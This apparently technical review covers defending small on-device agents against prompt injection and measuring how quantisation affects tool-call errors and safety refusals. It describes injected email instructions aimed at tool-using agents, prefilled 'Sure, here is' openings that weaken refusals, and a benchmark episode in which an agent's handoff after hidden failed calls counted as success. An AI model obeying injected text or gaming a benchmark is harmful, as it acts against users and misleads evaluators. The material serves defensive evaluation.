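Prompts, training and checks make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, and the harness can limit the harm if it does. Khodayari and colleagues note that an agent's developers decide which tools it can use and how to separate instructions from untrusted content. When the task is to summarise emails, the harness can run the model without tools and ignore anything in the output that looks like a tool call. An instruction injected into an email may then spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent forward any messages.

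Telling the model not to use its tools does not reliably stop it from using them. In IH-Benchmark, a system rule against all tool calls held in only 53.2% of the scenarios where the user's request conflicted with it.

Some tasks require passing information from an untrusted text to a tool. If the user wants the appointment in a dentist's email added to the calendar, the harness can run the model twice. The first pass reads the email without access to tools, and constrained decoding limits its output to a date and time. The second pass has the calendar tool and receives the user's request and the date and time, but not the email. An attacker can still supply a wrong date or time, but can't pass an instruction to the second pass. A free-text summary would not give this protection, because the first pass might copy an injected instruction into it.

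The separation has to last for the whole conversation. Suppose the user reads the summary and then says, "now tell Ana I'll be late". If the emails are still in the input when the harness makes `send_message` available, the model again has access to both the injected line and the tool. The harness should remove the emails and the summary first, even though the user then can't refer back to them without a new search.

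This approach does not work for a request such as "do what Ana asks in her email", because the email has to determine the action. The harness can still offer only the tools that the request is likely to need, and require the user to confirm before it sends or changes anything. None of these studies measured how well this separation works with a small model. But where the harness can separate the text from the tools, ordinary code protects against unwanted actions, so the protection does not depend on the model's size or precision.

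## Measuring what quantisation does to tool use

In most published tests, 4-bit quantisation lowers a language model's scores only slightly. *Are Large Language Models Economically Viable for Industry Deployment?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit models on chat, summarisation and answering questions from retrieved documents. The Llama models' 4-bit scores were between 99% and 101% of their 16-bit scores. Scores dropped only occasionally among models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, for example by 9.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen in chat.

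Tests like these grade one reply at a time. An agent makes many decisions in a row and sees the result of each, so a small loss could build up over a task, or the agent could notice its mistakes and correct them. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) was an early comparison of compressed models on agent tasks. At 4 bits, scores for planning a workflow and using tools fell by 1% to 3%, but scores on simulated applications, including science experiments and text games, fell by 10% to 15%. Some small models lost much more. Qwen2.5-3B lost up to half its score on some workflow tasks, while the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family lost nothing. The models also lost more when they had to write JSON than when they could write plain text. These scores don't show which mistakes became more common or how often the agents recovered from them.

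### The same score with twice the errors

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) recorded every tool call as well as the final score on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Only the agent has tools in the retail tasks, but in the telecom tasks the customer also has some, such as a speed test on their phone, which the agent has to ask them to run. Each domain has 114 tasks, and the agent attempts each one four times, which makes 456 episodes per condition. An episode ends early if the agent makes ten failed tool calls.

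The researchers tested six models of 9 to 35 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Four models ran in both retail and telecom, and two older Qwen models ran only in telecom, which gives ten comparisons between a 4-bit build and its original. The simulated customer was always the same 16-bit model. The error rate in the table measures the typical failure in each domain. In retail, it is the share of the agent's calls that referred to a customer, order or other record that the system could not find. In telecom, it is the share that were to a tool not on the agent's list.

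| Domain | Model | Score, 16-bit | Score, 4-bit | Error rate, 16-bit | Error rate, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Gemma-4-31B | 47.5% | 52.1% | 1.78% | 2.19% |
| Retail | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 51.8% | 47.6% | 4.18% | 5.65% |
| Retail | Qwen-3.6-27B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 1.70% | 1.58% |
| Retail | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 59.9% | 60.4% | 1.75% | 1.69% |
| Telecom | Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.51% | 38.26% |
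| Telecom | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.26% | 23.05% |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.26% |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.26% | 1.21% |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.61% | 0.43% |

None of the ten scores changed significantly once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, and five rose. However, the error rate in telecom rose significantly for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Gemma's rate almost doubled. Because the 4-bit agent also made more calls per episode, the number of calls to tools outside its list rose even more, from 649 to 1,646.

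Of the 24 names that Gemma used in these calls, 23 belonged to real tools on the customer's phone, so the agent was attempting the customer's part of the job.

In one episode, a customer travelling in France could not send picture messages. The 4-bit agent called `can_send_mms`, one of the customer's tools, four times in a row and received the same error each time. It then correctly worked out that the phone was on a 2G network and had the customer change the setting. When the messages still failed, it called `check_apn_settings`, another of the customer's tools, six times. The sixth call was its tenth failure, so the episode ended with a score of zero. The 16-bit agent made the same diagnosis but asked the customer to run the checks, and solved the problem without a failed call.

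### How the error budget hides the difference

An error budget is the number of failed tool calls an agent may make before the harness stops the task. With a budget of ten, most of the additional failures did not cause Gemma to fail the task. Failed calls rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per episode, but the agent still succeeded in 55% of episodes with at least one failed call, at either precision. The number of episodes that used up the budget rose from 5 to 46. All 46 scored zero, yet the overall score fell by only 1.3 points, so the agent would probably have failed many of them anyway.

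A developer can find out what a smaller budget would have done without running the agent again. The log needs to contain two facts about each episode: whether it succeeded, and how many calls failed. The success rate for a budget of K failed calls is then

S(K) = episodes that succeeded with at most K failed calls / all episodes

Suppose a developer runs ten episodes with an original model and ten with its 4-bit build, and each succeeds in seven. In the successful episodes, the original makes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4 failed calls, and the 4-bit build makes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The other three episodes for each model count as failures whatever the budget.

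| Failed calls allowed | Original | 4-bit build | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 points |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 20 points |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30 points |

Jang and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma-4-31B in telecom. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents was 1.3 points with ten failures allowed, 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. Reducing the number of failures allowed from ten to two lowered the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by about 25.

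If the budget hides the damage, tightening it should reveal a gap only where quantisation added many failed calls. As predicted, the gap widened by 15.4 points for Gemma-4-31B in telecom and by no more than 0.2 points in any other condition. Qwen-3.5-27B's errors had also risen significantly, but they were still too rare to matter. The evidence that a tighter budget reveals a gap therefore comes from only one model in one domain.

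Jang and colleagues treat these figures as projections and say that a new run with a tighter budget would be a stronger test. Such a run should give similar results if the agent does not know its budget, because it would then behave the same way until the harness stops it.

Each tester chooses the budget, so it is not always ten. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) ran a small part of the earlier τ-bench with limits of five errors and 20 steps. The amount of damage that a score fails to show can vary with the budget.

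### Close and clear decisions

Jang and colleagues explain the pattern by the margin at each step, which is the logit of the right option minus the highest logit among the other options. As in the earlier calendar example, the small shifts caused by rounding can reverse a decision only if the margin is small.

Suppose the agent in the telecom example must decide how to test picture messages. It can begin a message asking the customer to run the test, call the customer's tool itself, or call an unrelated tool. The logits in the table are invented. Rounding changes them by −0.2, +0.3 and +0.1 in both decisions.

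| Decision | Ask the customer | Call `can_send_mms` | Call an unrelated tool | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, original | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Close, 4-bit build | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Clear, original | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Clear, 4-bit build | 5.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

The margin falls by 0.5 in both cases. With greedy decoding, the build makes the wrong call in the close decision and still asks the customer in the clear one. If the shift instead varied between decisions, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, it would reverse about 34% of decisions as close as the first and fewer than one in a trillion of those as clear as the second.

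The example also suggests why the build makes few new kinds of error. When the right option loses its lead, it is replaced by the runner-up, which is usually a mistake that the original already makes in similar situations. The unrelated tool starts 3.5 behind, so it is very unlikely to be chosen. In Gemma's logs, only 3 of the 1,646 calls outside the list named a tool that the original had never wrongly called. Calls to `can_send_mms` rose from 148 to 484 and calls to `check_network_status` from 142 to 314. Across all the names, the frequencies at 16 and 4 bits had a correlation of 0.97. The Qwen-3.6 models almost never called the customer's tools at 16 bits, which suggests that they had few close decisions for rounding to reverse.

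Jang and colleagues did not record the logits, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect. Other studies have measured margins directly, though not in agents that call tools:

- *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition. The top token changes only if some competitor gains more on it than the original gap between them. The typical change to a logit in its tests was only about 0.026, too small to lift the third-placed token past the second.
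- *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studied two models that fill in tokens in parallel instead of in order. With 4-bit weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers), 47% and 51% of the choices with a margin below 0.1 changed. Rounding had in effect turned them into coin tosses.
- *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested quantised reward models, which score answers so that a program can pick the better one. It expressed each margin in units of the typical shift caused by rounding. Between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had an original margin of less than two units.

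The explanation doesn't predict the size of the effect, because a shift in the logits can turn a close wrong decision into a right one as easily as the reverse. When *The Vulnerability Window* used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a judge, 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of its decisions, but accuracy moved by only 0.07 points because the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers were at least twice as likely to change under quantisation as its right ones, because the wrong answers had smaller margins.

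Gemma's errors doubled, so quantisation must have turned more right decisions wrong than wrong decisions right. The original model may have made many more narrowly right decisions than narrowly wrong ones. Or, since a build's rounding errors never change, they may have pushed similar decisions the same way each time. The logs don't show which happened, or why the error rate of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which started at almost the same level, rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%. A high error rate in the original is therefore a warning, but it does not predict how much worse the quantised build will be.

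Random shifts may also poorly describe what happens in small models. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, 23.6% of decisions were predicted to change, but 37.6% did. Some of the changed decisions had margins so large that rounding should almost never have reversed them.

### Evidence against a general rule

In eight of the ten comparisons, 4-bit quantisation caused no significant rise in errors. At 8 bits, errors did not rise significantly in any condition, and no score fell significantly. Qwen-3.5-9B, the model closest to phone size, made slightly fewer errors at 4 bits than at 16, though the difference could be due to chance.

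The quantisation settings also differed between the two families. Both used AWQ-style rounding, but the Gemma builds used groups of 32 weights and the Qwen builds used groups of 128. Smaller groups are normally more accurate, so group size probably does not explain why Gemma did worse. Quantising both families with the same settings would show whether it does.

Quantisation also changed some agents in ways other than making the same errors more frequent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents of 7 to 32 billion parameters 115 programming problems, three times each. An agent could run its program and revise it up to five times. Quantising to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ caused no significant loss of accuracy, but it sometimes changed how the agents worked. Over the three runs, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10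 after running some. The AWQ build solved none without running code and 25 after running some. On a phone, a similar change would mean more passes through the model, longer waits and more battery use for almost the same score.

Mehboob and colleagues found that quantisation changed how the 24-billion-parameter coding model Devstral-Small failed. Crashes fell from about 53 per run to 37 with AWQ and 39 with GPTQ, while wrong answers and timeouts became more common. The drop in crashes is not necessarily an improvement, because a program that finishes with a wrong answer is harder to notice than one that crashes.

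With more severe rounding, even clear decisions can fail. Prejzner tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters at six precisions on the weather tasks described earlier. None declined steadily between 8 and 3 bits, and all three collapsed at 2:

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion | 80.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron, 7 billion | 44.8% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
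| Llama-PLLuM, 8 billion | 19.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

The 11-billion-parameter model's dip at 4 bits could be due to chance, since it was no longer significant after Prejzner removed duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. But it shows why a developer should not assume that a build is safe because a smaller one passed. The model's errors at 8 bits would also have been a poor guide to its errors at 2 bits, which were mostly the invented answers described earlier.

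### What the repair prompt changed

Jang and colleagues also tried a repair prompt. The harness compared each call with the tool list before running it. If the tool or its arguments were invalid, the harness returned an error and asked the model for a corrected call, up to three times. For Gemma-4-31B in telecom, the results were:

| | 16-bit | 16-bit with repair | 4-bit | 4-bit with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
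| Calls outside the tool list | 19.5% | 0.4% | 38.3% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 0.07 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| Episodes that used up the budget | 5 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Score | 66.7% | 68.9% | 65.4% | 71.3% |

The 4-bit build's gain of 5.9 points was the only significant change in score among 15 combinations of model and precision. Quantisation had also added the most errors to that build. Where there were few errors to repair, the prompt had little effect on scores or lowered them slightly. The 4-bit Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 4.2 points lower with the prompt, though this could be due to chance.

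The fall in failed calls looks larger than it was because the harness no longer counted every bad attempt. In one episode, it rejected eight calls in four turns, but the log recorded no tool errors. The agent then told the customer it was having technical difficulties and passed the case to a human, which the benchmark counted as a success. An agent on a phone has no human to take over the case. Each rejected call also requires another pass through the model, so developers should log rejected calls and count them against the budget.

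It is not entirely clear why the prompt worked. Jang and colleagues credit a reminder of the tool list, but the message shown in their paper contains only the error and a request for a corrected call. The harness leaves the rejected call in the input while the model tries again. Gumaan found that this makes some very small models more likely to repeat the call, so the prompt might work less well on a phone. Constrained decoding would block names outside the list from the start, but the model could then choose the wrong tool from the list.

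Ordinary code can also repair faulty tool calls. At 8 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model in Prejzner's tests often wrote the name of its third tool in the field where the word `call_tool` belonged. A program that corrected such calls raised the model's success rate from 44.8% to 56.7%. The same program did not help the 11-billion-parameter model, which did not make this mistake.

### Tests at phone sizes

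Most of the models in these studies are too large for a phone. Very small models can lose much of their accuracy on single tool calls when quantised. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that quantisation cut the accuracy of Gemma-3 1B from 23.9% to 8.7%, and that of Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning from 62.3% to 16.8%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning fell only from 94.1% to 93.5% in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M. The paper suggests that reasoning lets a model correct errors caused by rounding. But Qwen3-4B is also much larger than the other two models, so these figures alone cannot show whether reasoning or size kept its loss small.

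The closest test of whole tasks is *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026). Each agent attempted 15 tasks five times each, such as cleaning public-transport data and writing a report. The agents had tools to read, write and edit files and to run commands. Both versions of each model ran in llama.cpp with an 8-bit KV cache, so only the precision of the weights differed.

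| Model | 16-bit | Q4_K_M | Difference (4-bit minus 16-bit), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 9.3% | 10.7% | +1.3 points (−8.0 to +10.7) |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 69.3% | 77.3% | +8.0 points (−1.3 to +17.3) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 81.3% | 80.0% | −1.3 points (−10.7 to +8.0) |

Model size mattered far more than precision here. At 4 bits, the success rate rose from 10.7% with 2 billion parameters to 77.3% with 4 billion. Halving the number of bits per weight twice made no detectable difference, but the intervals are wide, and for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models they are consistent with a loss of 8 to 11 percentage points.

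The test harness may also have hidden some damage by tolerating repeated errors. It stopped an attempt only after eight malformed calls in a row, eight repeats of a failed call or 20 repeats of an identical one. Among the 4-bit Qwen builds, which went up to 35 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter build accounted for all 18 failures from malformed calls and all 13 from loops. This breakdown does not include the 16-bit models, so it cannot show whether the original 2-billion-parameter model got stuck just as often. None of the studies described here compares error rates by type between a build and its original for an agent of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the developer of such an agent has to measure them.

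### Measuring a build for a particular device

The developer should test with the prompt and harness that will ship, because changing either can reverse the result. Hu compared 8-bit and 4-bit builds on order-management tasks in which one tool call failed temporarily. On tasks that both builds of Qwen2.5-7B could complete without the failure, the 4-bit build recovered more often by 50 points with one prompt, while the 8-bit build recovered more often by 35 points with another. With Llama-3.1-8B and one of the prompts, the 8-bit build led by 28.3 points across all tasks when the harness accepted an expression such as `200.0 * 0.5` in place of the final amount, but trailed by 15.0 points when the harness required a plain number and strict JSON.

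With the prompt and harness fixed, the measurement has four steps:

1. **Run both versions.** Give the original and the build the same tasks, several times each. Run the original twice as well, to see how much the results change by chance. When Jang and colleagues repeated one of their conditions, the score moved by about 1.5 points.
2. **Log every attempted call.** Record the type of each failure, meaning the harness check that caught it, and whether the call repeats an earlier failure. Include the calls that the harness rejects or repairs.
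3. **Compare each type separately.** Use both the share of calls that fail and the number of failures per task, because a build that makes more calls can fail more often at the same rate. A total can hide a change such as Devstral's, where one type of failure replaced another.
4. **Recompute success at the real budget.** Use the number of failures that the finished product will allow. If the harness stops at the second failed call, only one failure is compatible with success, so K is 1.

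The practical limit is often much lower than ten failed calls. The bicycle-hire agent described at the start stops after eight turns, so it could never make ten failed calls one at a time. If the product has a step cap, the developer should count only the episodes that succeeded within both that cap and the limit on failed calls. Battery life and the user's patience may set a lower limit than either.

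An error budget covers only calls that return an error. If the calendar agent moves the wrong meeting on the first attempt, the task will count as a success under S(K) at every budget unless the test also checks the final state of the calendar.

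## What audits found about refusal after quantisation

An agent can make valid tool calls for the right person and still do harm if that person asks for something harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, and quantisation then rounds the weights that this training adjusted. Some audits found 4-bit builds that refuse far less often than the original models, some found little change, and some found builds that refuse more often.

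### Safety tuning and refusal scoring

After its first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for a phishing email. In safety tuning, the developer trains it further on harmful requests, with refusals as the preferred replies. According to the research that Kaya reviews, whether the tuned model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply. If the reply has already begun "Sure, here is", the model is much more likely to continue with the harmful content.

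To calculate a refusal rate, an auditor must decide which replies count as refusals. The easiest way is to search for keywords. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine terms, including "I can't", "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The table applies this rule to three invented replies to a request for a phishing email.

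| Reply | Keyword score | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| "That would be a crime, so I won't write it." | Complied | Refused |
| "Here is the email. Sending it is illegal." The email follows. | Refused | Complied |
| "The email is an email for the email of the email" | Complied | Neither |

A judge model, which reads the request and the whole reply, avoids many of these mistakes. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) compares keyword and judge scores for the same replies. Across six precisions of Mistral-7B, keywords gave refusal rates of 12% to 29% and the judge gave 83% to 93%, because this model refuses in unusual words.

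Judges also mislabel replies. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and compared the results with a judge's labels. In this test, the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of the replies as harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% as harmful. Much of the gap came from the 128-token limit on replies. Many replies opened like a refusal and had only begun to comply when they reached the limit, and the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared. Li and colleagues stopped replies at 64 tokens, so their test could miss even more of this late compliance.

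A judge can also react to tone. *Style Over Substance* (2026) added comments with no new content to replies that judges had scored correctly. This reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, but at most 0.6% of verdicts from the other language models tested. If quantisation changes how a model words its replies, a judge in an audit may therefore report a change in refusal that did not happen.

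### Builds that kept their quality and lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) presents the study covered by the Banterhearts report. The study tested six models of 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Forty were GGUF files at 2 to 16 bits, and the other 11 were 4-bit builds, five AWQ and six GPTQ. Each combination received 468 safety prompts and 735 quality prompts. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

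Kadadekar classed a build as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, and seven of them were AWQ or GPTQ builds. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points, but those are keyword scores. Banterhearts also lists the judge's figures for seven of the nine:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal, keywords | Change in refusal, judge |
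|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

On the judge's figures, the last two builds would not count as hidden dangers, but the other five still lost between 22 and 44 points. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the paper also gives a maximum judge-scored change of 56.8 points for AWQ, which is larger than any in this list. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the classifications changed. But the classifications are based on keyword scores, so agreement between the two judges does little to confirm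 them.

The common llama.cpp format Q4_K_M did much better. By the judge's measure, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points across the six Q4_K_M builds. Keyword matching had suggested a 10-point fall for Llama-3.2-3B in this format, but the judge found that this build refused every harmful request.

A difference in software seriously weakens the comparison between formats. The GGUF files ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers. Every baseline was a GGUF file, so a lower refusal rate in an AWQ or GPTQ build could come from the rounding or from the change of software, as Banterhearts acknowledges. The quality scores also suggest that something besides rounding changed. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B, BERTScore rose by more than 8 points, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, rose by more than 25. Rounding errors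 would not normally raise the scores this much, but a different prompt format or reply length could.

### Why a quality score cannot replace a safety test

The quality test did not catch these losses. A developer who checked only BERTScore would have approved the 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B builds as improvements. The quality prompts contained no harmful requests, and the score depends on the whole reply, while refusal depends largely on how the reply begins. A build can therefore answer harmless questions as well as before and still begin more of its replies to harmful ones with "Sure". Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, has the same limitation. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found that quantising Mistral-7B's KV cache eliminated 15.2% of its refusals but raised perplexity by only 3%.

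Quality and refusal do not always fall together after quantisation, so a quality score is not a reliable warning that refusal has dropped. In Kadadekar's tests, BERTScore and keyword refusal had a correlation of +0.94 across the builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The AWQ build of that model lost 13.7 points of quality and 24.6 points of refusal, so a quality test would have caught it. For Phi-2, however, the correlation was −0.69. With all the models combined it was about +0.13, which describes none of them well.

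Kadadekar examined 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure across six models, and in every pair the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would have the same sign only one time in 32, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would be split by chance alone. The result is therefore not strong evidence that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models. It does show that these models have no common relationship between quality and safety on which a developer could base a threshold.

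Kadadekar proposes a different screen that measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 builds that were not baselines. However, Kadadekar set its weights and cut-offs using the same builds. Part of its success may also come from the keyword scorer, which misses refusals that use new wording. In the GPTQ build of Phi-2, for example, the refusal rate was 3.2% by keywords and 41.9% according to the judge. Since the screen needs replies to harmful requests, a developer who uses it has already done most of the work needed for a direct test.

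### Audits that found little or no loss

Studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about 4-bit quantisation. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that 8-bit builds stayed as safe as their originals, while 4-bit builds tended to be less safe, by 10.5% for Llama 3. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. In 2025, Kharinaev and colleagues audited 66 quantised variants, using a judge they had checked against human labels. According to Kaya's summary, no quantisation method was consistently the safest.

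Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They used six temperatures from 0 to 1 and collected about 322,000 responses, or roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature. Six judge models scored the responses. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained a harmful reply, stayed the same or fell at 4 bits in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantisation, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

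Kadadekar's results do not fit Prasad and Pal's rule of thumb that 4-bit quantisation can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. By the judge's measure, the original Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B refused practically every harmful request, but refusal fell by 37 and 23 points in their AWQ builds. Either strong alignment in the original model gives less protection than Prasad and Pal suggest, or the change of software caused much of the loss.

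Quantising a model with AWQ or GPTQ does not always reduce refusal. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B answered 92.9% of the English jailbreak prompts safely before quantisation, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ. The standard deviations were about 3 points, so even Llama's changes are small.

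### Audits of small models in late 2026

The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues covers models that fit on phones and laptops. They quantised six models to NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, and gave the original and quantised versions the same 100 harmful requests. They reported how many replies changed from refusal to compliance or the reverse, and how many of the original's refusals the quantised version lost. They did not report the number of new refusals, but subtracting the second count from the first gives it.

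| Model | Replies that changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 9 | 9 |

For 4-bit quantisation, Li and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that compression systematically weakens safety. Only Gemma-2-2B lost more refusals than it gained, by three requests out of 100, and Llama-3.2-1B gained eleven more than it lost. Many individual decisions did change, and each lost refusal is a request that the original model declined and the quantised build answered. Some of the changes may come from the keyword scorer, since a build that starts adding the word "illegal" to its answers would seem to refuse more.

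Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, used a judge instead of keywords to score replies. They tested two small Qwen3 models at 16 bits, at 8 bits, with AWQ, and with round-to-nearest at 4 bits. SORRY-Bench is a set of unsafe requests, and DeceptionBench tests whether a model goes along with requests to deceive. The table shows the share of requests the models complied with (lower is safer) and the share of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's replies that were mostly repetition.

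| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SORRY-Bench | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeceptionBench | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SORRY-Bench | 56.7% | 59.8% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, incoherent replies | 3.1% | 3.8% | 7.6% | 42.0% |

The 21-point rise in the smaller model may partly reflect incoherent replies, which rose by 39 points. When asked for an insult, for example, the model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating". Such text is useless to someone with harmful intentions, but a scorer that has to choose between refusal and compliance may count it as compliance. An audit of small models needs a separate category for incoherent replies, because otherwise one scorer can rate a damaged build as dangerous while another rates it as safe.

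The larger model stayed coherent, so its results are better evidence about safety. With 300 requests per test, the rise from 14.7% to 19.0% could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point rise on DeceptionBench is less likely to be. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that DeceptionBench's morally grey requests are more sensitive to quantisation than SORRY-Bench's more obvious violations. The same simple 4-bit build scored 82.3% for following clear instructions, against 83.3% for the original, so an instruction-following test would not have revealed the change either.

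### Temperature

Rounding changes the logits once, when the developer quantises the model, whereas sampling adds randomness to every reply. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with either a refusal or "Sure", and the refusal's logit is higher by a margin *m*. The probability of a refusal at temperature *T* is then 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*/*T*)). The table shows two requests with invented margins.

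| Request | Margin | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 100% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| B | −1 | 0% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Average refusal rate | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average refusal rate does not change, but individual decisions become unreliable. At temperature 1, 39% of pairs of replies to request A contain one refusal and one compliant reply. A user who sends the request five times has a 79% chance of receiving at least one compliant reply, although the model would refuse every time under greedy decoding.

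Prasad and Pal found this pattern in real models. At temperature 1, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantisation and temperature together mostly did no more damage than expected from their separate effects. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of decisions that flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. The average compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies were less coherent.

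The effect of temperature on average harmfulness depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that Llama-based models were always more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no clear difference. For a given request, a lower temperature can be less safe. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), Llama-2-7B refused a request at temperature 0.9 and complied at 0.7.

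A developer should test refusal at the temperature the product will use, with several replies per request, and report both the average rate of harmful replies and the number of requests that produced at least one. Greedy decoding removes the variation between attempts, but a prompt that gets a harmful reply once will get it every time, on every device with the same build and software.

### Bias

Audits of bias often use BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions don't contain enough information to say which person did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that relies on stereotypes names one of the people anyway.

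Average scores on BBQ change little at moderate precision. Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 300 questions and measured 42.0% accuracy for the original model, 44.0% with AWQ and 39.0% with simple 4-bit rounding. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 50.4%, 50.3% and 47.8%. In the Banterhearts data, the bias scores of the 5-bit GGUF builds stayed within about 4 points of the baseline in all six models, while the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 6 points worse.

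An average score can stay stable while many answers change, as *Accuracy is Not All You Need* showed for general questions. If a build gives eight new stereotyped answers in every 100 and corrects seven old ones, its score falls by one point although 15 answers have changed. If the eight new errors all concern one group and the seven corrections concern others, the build has become noticeably worse for that group.

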